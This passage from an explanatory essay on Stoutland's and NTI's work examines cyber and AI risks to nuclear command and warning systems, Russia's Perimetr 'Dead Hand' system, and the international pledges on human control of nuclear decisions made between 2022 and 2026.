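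The Pentagon has meanwhile begun a much larger network. It wants at least 300 to 500 warning satellites in low orbit to complement the few large ones, according to *Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile Threat Tracking System Deliver*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The Pentagon plans to award contracts for a new batch every two years and replace each batch about five years after launch, but it had no schedule for the whole system, GAO (2026) found. Hundreds of satellites would be hard for an attacker to blind, but they will also produce more data than people can examine by hand, which strengthens the case for machine learning. Each new batch will also need its own security testing.

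### Buying before securing

Dumbacher and Stoutland's most concrete criticism was that the Pentagon was buying digital weapons faster than it was learning to protect them. They relied heavily on a 2018 GAO audit of weapons in development, which reported that testers had found serious weaknesses in systems that program officials believed were secure. Using fairly simple tools, the testers had taken control of some systems and mostly gone unnoticed.

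Dumbacher and Stoutland blamed incentives as well as technology. The Pentagon judged program managers on cost, schedule and performance, and many managers knew more about hardware than software. A RAND study they cited found that some people in the Air Force's nuclear programs feared being "laughed out of the room" if they asked for more resources. At least four of the 46 programs described no cybersecurity measures of their own in public documents and relied on department-wide ones.

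Lin (2021), in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, explained why the problem tends to get worse with each new system. Users want more functions, which make software more complex and create more places for flaws. Security measures also slow people down, so users often bypass them. Many senior officers considered the cyber threat to the existing command network "fairly minimal", which Lin attributed to the network's isolation. Even its newer parts plugged into old, hardwired connections. The planned replacement would use internet-style networking and connect to far more of the military, giving up much of that protection.

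Most of the evidence for the charge concerns conventional weapons, and one nuclear program looks better. Testers of the B61-12 bomb's tail kit found a cyber weakness in only one component, and thought they could reduce or remove the weakness without much time or money. Discovering a problem late can be expensive, though. Problems with an electrical part, unrelated to hacking, delayed the same bomb by almost two years and added up to $700 million to its cost.

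Recent audits suggest that the habit persists, at least in conventional programs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Army received its first battery of a new mid-range missile system in September 2023 but did not hold the program's first tabletop exercise on cyber threats until May 2025. Later tests found weaknesses that earlier tests had identified, though the program expected its next software update to fix most of them. The Army also fielded a battery of hypersonic missiles while that program's cybersecurity strategy was still under review, although repeated exercises had found no recurring weaknesses. Neither weapon is nuclear, so these findings do not show how secure the nuclear programs are.

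Schedule pressure has not eased either. The average major program in the 2026 assessment needs more than 12 years to deliver a first capability. Of 40 programs that entered the Pentagon's fast-track process between 2018 and 2025, 18 entered with immature technology. Delay leaves more time for security work but also increases the pressure to skip it, because the old equipment keeps aging.

### What they recommended

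Dumbacher and Stoutland wanted digital systems to meet minimum standards of security and reliability before being used in the nuclear forces. The standards would cover intrusion, loss of access in a crisis, corrupted data, and whether anyone could explain an automated system's output. Outside testers would confirm the results before a system went into service, and testing would continue afterward. This would give program managers a reason to take security as seriously as cost and schedule. But the proposal gives no figure for how reliable a system must be, which is the hardest part to settle. Judging by the arithmetic above, a demanding figure may be impossible to demonstrate.

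Dumbacher and Stoutland also called for tests designed for digital nuclear systems, because existing procedures mostly checked whether a product met its requirements. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, had recommended also looking for failures outside the conditions the designers expected. Dumbacher and Stoutland said the government should seriously consider another approach if a system could not pass.

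Lin's 2021 article adds two practical measures. Designers should first build a simple system that performs only the few functions essential to nuclear command. The military should then run the old and new systems side by side for an extended period and compare their outputs. That would be expensive, but it would check the new system against one whose operators have spent decades finding and fixing faults. The comparison would work less well for rare events, since both systems might agree every day for years without facing anything like an attack.

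Dumbacher and Stoutland's last recommendation in 2020 was to consider what digital equipment means for nuclear policy and posture. They were more cautious than the 2018 report, which had called for changes in policy and deployment and put more decision time first among its remedies. They turned most of this into questions, such as whether cyber and AI risks "should" lead the government to consider changing its posture at all. Some of the people they interviewed suggested taking missiles off high alert or giving up land-based missiles, while others thought land-based missiles might be less exposed to hacking than submarines or bombers and therefore worth keeping as insurance.

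## Where must a human decide, and what has been settled since?

In all three texts, Stoutland assumed that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the 2019 essay in Boulanin's volume, Stoutland called it "a bit of good news" that Americans seemed to agree on this, and cited a 2018 interview with General Hyten, who then led Strategic Command. The harder question is how much of the preceding work machines can take over. A president may still make the final decision while software detects missiles, assesses whether they are real and drafts possible responses.

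Stoutland thought faster warfare might eventually put the agreement in question. Other countries might also see things differently, especially those less sure that their weapons would survive a first strike.

### "Decide under attack"

The study group behind the 2018 report had already argued about the "decide under attack" option, in which a human gives the order but may not be there when it takes effect. The order might take effect ten hours later, for example, and might also depend on a condition, such as confirmation that a nuclear attack had happened and of who was responsible.

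Supporters said a delayed order would let the president cancel the response if the warning proved false. They thought it would also strengthen deterrence, because the response would still follow if the attack was real. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer recorded that opponents feared a president would find a delayed order easier to give. Opponents also feared that cancelling the order might fail for technical or procedural reasons, and that another country might attack first if it learned of the order through a leak.

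Some members were also uneasy about taking the human out of the loop. If the president was incapacitated during the ten hours, the forces would carry out a response chosen before anyone knew the size of the attack, and it was unclear who could lawfully change it. They were right to worry if the forces would launch without further orders. If the order instead lapses unless the president or a successor confirms it, a person still makes the last decision, but the response loses the certainty that supporters liked. A human gives an order in both versions, so a rule that only requires a human in the loop would allow either.

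### The Dead Hand

The Soviet Union built a system in which silence could mean launch. Western writers call it Dead Hand, and Russians call it Perimetr. The Soviet government ordered its development in 1974, and it entered service in 1985. Petr Topychkanov, in another chapter of Boulanin's volume, describes how it works:

1. A person puts the system on alert, or it goes on alert by itself when sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space confirm a nuclear attack.
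2. It asks the General Staff for a yes or no. If the president is alive and reachable, the General Staff passes the question on.
3. If the General Staff does not reply, the system asks through the president's nuclear briefcase.
4. If there is still no reply, it asks any command center of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles.
5. If nobody answers at all, it starts the retaliation.

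Authorized commanders can see each change in the system's status and cancel it. Topychkanov therefore says that the system keeps a human in the loop but also allows fully automated operation. A human remains in the loop only as long as someone is alive and connected. The system exists for when nobody is, and the last human decision would then be the earlier one to leave it switched on.

Accounts differ on how much of this ever worked. According to one reference book on Russian nuclear forces, the full version never went into operation. Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 2009 that it had, and that Russia kept upgrading it. According to Topychkanov, Russia froze the system in 1995, and the commander of the missile forces said in 2011 that it was working again.

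Dumbacher and Stoutland found no sign in 2020 that the United States was considering a Dead Hand of its own. They quoted Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who wanted AI throughout the department but called nuclear command and control the "one area where I pause".

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, a 2019 article in War on the Rocks, the deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly fast and can maneuver, were leaving presidents too little time to respond. They suggested an AI system that could detect an attack and direct nuclear forces, with responses chosen in advance. Luke O'Brien replied in the same publication that the United States should not pursue the idea.

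Lowther and McGiffin identified a real problem, since the time for a decision may well shrink. But their remedy would be riskier than Perimetr in one respect, because a system meant to make up for short warning would have to act on the warning itself. Perimetr waits for evidence that a nuclear attack has happened and then tries to reach a human who can decide. Acting on warning would expose the system to the false alarms and spoofing that worried Stoutland. The system would also matter most for land-based missiles, because submarines can retaliate later on a human order.

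### What reaches the president

In September 1983, the Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were coming. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at its command center, had no authority to launch, but he had to interpret the display and report to his superiors. He and his team could not establish that the alarm was false, but he told his superiors it was, reportedly on instinct. His is probably the best-known human decision in a nuclear false alarm, yet a promise that only humans will order a launch would not have prevented the Soviet Union from replacing him with software.

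*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a later NTI paper by Hruby and Miller (2021), describes how the United States and Russia place people differently in the warning process. In the United States, NORAD analysts pass an alert to military and political leaders only if they believe it. In Russia, the system automatically warns the leadership, while the duty officer reports through a separate channel and can argue for blocking the warning.

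Specialists would call the American analysts "in the loop", because the warning goes no further until they approve it. A person "on the loop" supervises a machine that acts unless someone steps in, and a person "out of the loop" neither approves nor supervises. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led the US command responsible for defending North America, told Congress that missile detection should move from humans "in the loop" to humans "on the loop" to use the machines' speed. His proposal would not have changed the president's authority to launch.

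Warning systems are already partly automated, as Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, and AI could change how they process, verify and present information. Dumbacher and Stoutland had asked where in that process a person should check the software's reading of the radar data, but they did not answer the question.

In the earlier worked example, spoofing left about 1,010 false warnings among 990 real ones. Suppose officers can check independent data and reject nine in ten of the false warnings. About 91% of the warnings that reach the president are then real. If the officers see only the software's conclusion and reject one in ten of the false warnings, about 909 get through and the figure falls to 52%. These rejection rates are invented, but the president decides in both cases, so a promise of human control over the launch decision alone would be kept in both.

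Officers may also stop checking a machine's advice carefully. Hruby and Miller describe research in which people at first distrust such advice, especially when it contradicts their experience, but some eventually trust it over their own expert judgment, a tendency known as automation bias. An officer who has seen a warning system give correct answers for ten years may therefore be a poor check on it. A person would also be in the loop if someone used fake audio or video of an order to trick crews into launching, a possibility raised in another chapter of Boulanin's volume.

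Software can also shape human decisions during planning. Dumbacher and Stoutland reported that humans "seem to remain in the loop" in Strategic Command's planning network, but they quoted a description of the tool as "right in the decision-making process". If software draws up three options and a president picks one, the president has made the decision but may never have considered a fourth option that the software left out.

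### Promises since 2022

When Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021, they knew of no public US statement on automated control of nuclear weapons, although analysts agreed that the United States would keep humans in charge. In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar joint promise earlier that year in a paper for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference.

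The word "informing" makes these promises broader than a rule about launch. They should also cover warning, and perhaps the preparation of options. But neither document lists which actions are critical or specifies what the human has to do. An analyst who reviews raw radar data and one who clicks to accept a computer's assessment might both satisfy the requirement.

China had no public policy on the question in 2021. In November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not cover early warning.

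In December 2024 Congress made it policy, in the annual defense act, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks on messages from commanders and the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. A stricter bill from 2023 would have banned federal spending on any system that let AI launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it expired when that Congress ended.

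Strategic Command has taken much the same position. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that AI could help leaders decide faster but must never decide for them. He was therefore asking for more AI in the steps before a launch decision while insisting that humans make the decision itself.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI across nuclear command, control and communications. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already promised human control, so the two countries' votes suggest that they object to other countries defining the principle rather than to the principle itself.

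The most recent reported agreement came from the talks between Donald Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. After returning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The quoted remarks do not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation.

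*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement may be broader than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional weapons, but its word "involved" is weaker than the earlier statement's "control".

| Statement | Does it cover the launch decision? | Does it cover warning and planning? |
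|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | Warning, if "critical to informing" the president; planning is less clear |
| British, French and US paper, 2022 | Yes | The same |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Yes | No |
| US defense act, 2024 | Yes, in carrying out the president's decision | Not directly, though it covers checks on orders |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Yes | Warning, as part of the command system; planning is less clear |
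| Trump–Xi agreement, 2026, as Bessent described it | By implication | Unclear |

Only the defense act is law, but its relevant passage is a statement of policy with no penalty. A later administration can replace a posture review, and General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments.

### Would the promises hold?

Stoutland's warning about less secure nuclear states came from Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who had spoken at an NTI seminar in November 2018. A government that expects to lose its leaders or its weapons in a first strike has more reason to want automated retaliation. On this view, the governments that most fear a first strike are the least likely to keep a promise of human control.

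Perimetr's history fits this argument fairly well. The Soviet Union built it when it feared a disarming American strike, and Russia froze it when relations improved. Russia later revived it, but officials never explained why. Automation protects a government only against losing its leaders or communications, not against losing its missiles. In 2018 Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that Perimetr would be of little use if the United States put intermediate-range missiles in Europe, because too few Russian weapons might survive for it to launch. A country in that position would gain more from mobile missiles or submarines than from automation. A false launch by its own automated system could also bring about the attack it feared.

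Horowitz's argument implies that China should find automation more tempting than the United States or Russia does, because its arsenal is smaller, yet Xi endorsed human control in 2024. Either the temptation is weaker than Horowitz suggests, or the promise was easy to make because nobody can check it.

Checking whether a nuclear command system waits for a human decision would be very difficult. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but whether a system waits may depend on a few lines of secret code, which a government could change the day after an inspection. No nuclear power is likely to show a rival how its command system works, since that would also show the rival how to attack it.

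Some arms control specialists therefore think that the existing promises are only a start. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". One such safeguard would require officers to confirm any warning using sensor data that the software has not already interpreted. Governments could adopt this rule without inspections, and each would have its own reasons to comply, because no leader wants to start a nuclear war by mistake. But following the rule would take time that the president might not have.

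Hruby and Miller wanted governments to state publicly what human operators do in their nuclear systems and what limits they put on AI. They called automated retaliation highly risky and said states should avoid it. They also favored a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons, such as a nuclear-armed vehicle that finds its own way to a target, until people understand the technology better. Such a weapon could leave port on a president's order and still make choices afterward that no human reviewed, and most of the promises in the table do not cover that stage.

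### How much of this came from Stoutland?

The clearest documented influence is on NTI's own later work. Hruby and Miller cite the 2020 report and say they want to deepen the discussion by looking at particular uses of AI. Jill Hruby had been a special consultant on that report, and in 2021 she became head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US warheads. She knew the report's argument well, but that does not show that it changed the agency's decisions.

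NTI's leaders also campaigned for a "failsafe" review, an independent examination of whether US nuclear weapons and their warning and command systems were protected against accidents, false warnings and unauthorized use. Congress required one in the defense act for fiscal year 2022. Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn, two of the campaign's main voices, had co-chaired the study group behind the 2018 report and signed its foreword, in which they asked whether policy should change to limit the harm from cyberattacks. The review is probably the closest this line of work has come to a policy result. It was more NTI's result than Stoutland's, and Nunn had been interested in preventing accidental nuclear war for decades.

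The link to the promises on human control is much weaker. The 2022 posture review does not credit Stoutland or NTI for its wording, and human launch authority was established US policy before Stoutland wrote about it, as the 2019 essay made clear. The promise to keep humans involved in informing the president is closer to what Dumbacher and Stoutland asked for in 2020, but military officers and other researchers were raising the same concern.

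Many of those researchers knew each other. James Acton and Herbert Lin, whose later work supports parts of Stoutland's case, both belonged to the 2018 study group, where Lin was already arguing that cyber threats made changes in nuclear posture necessary. Their agreement with Stoutland is therefore not independent confirmation, and it is hard to say who persuaded whom.
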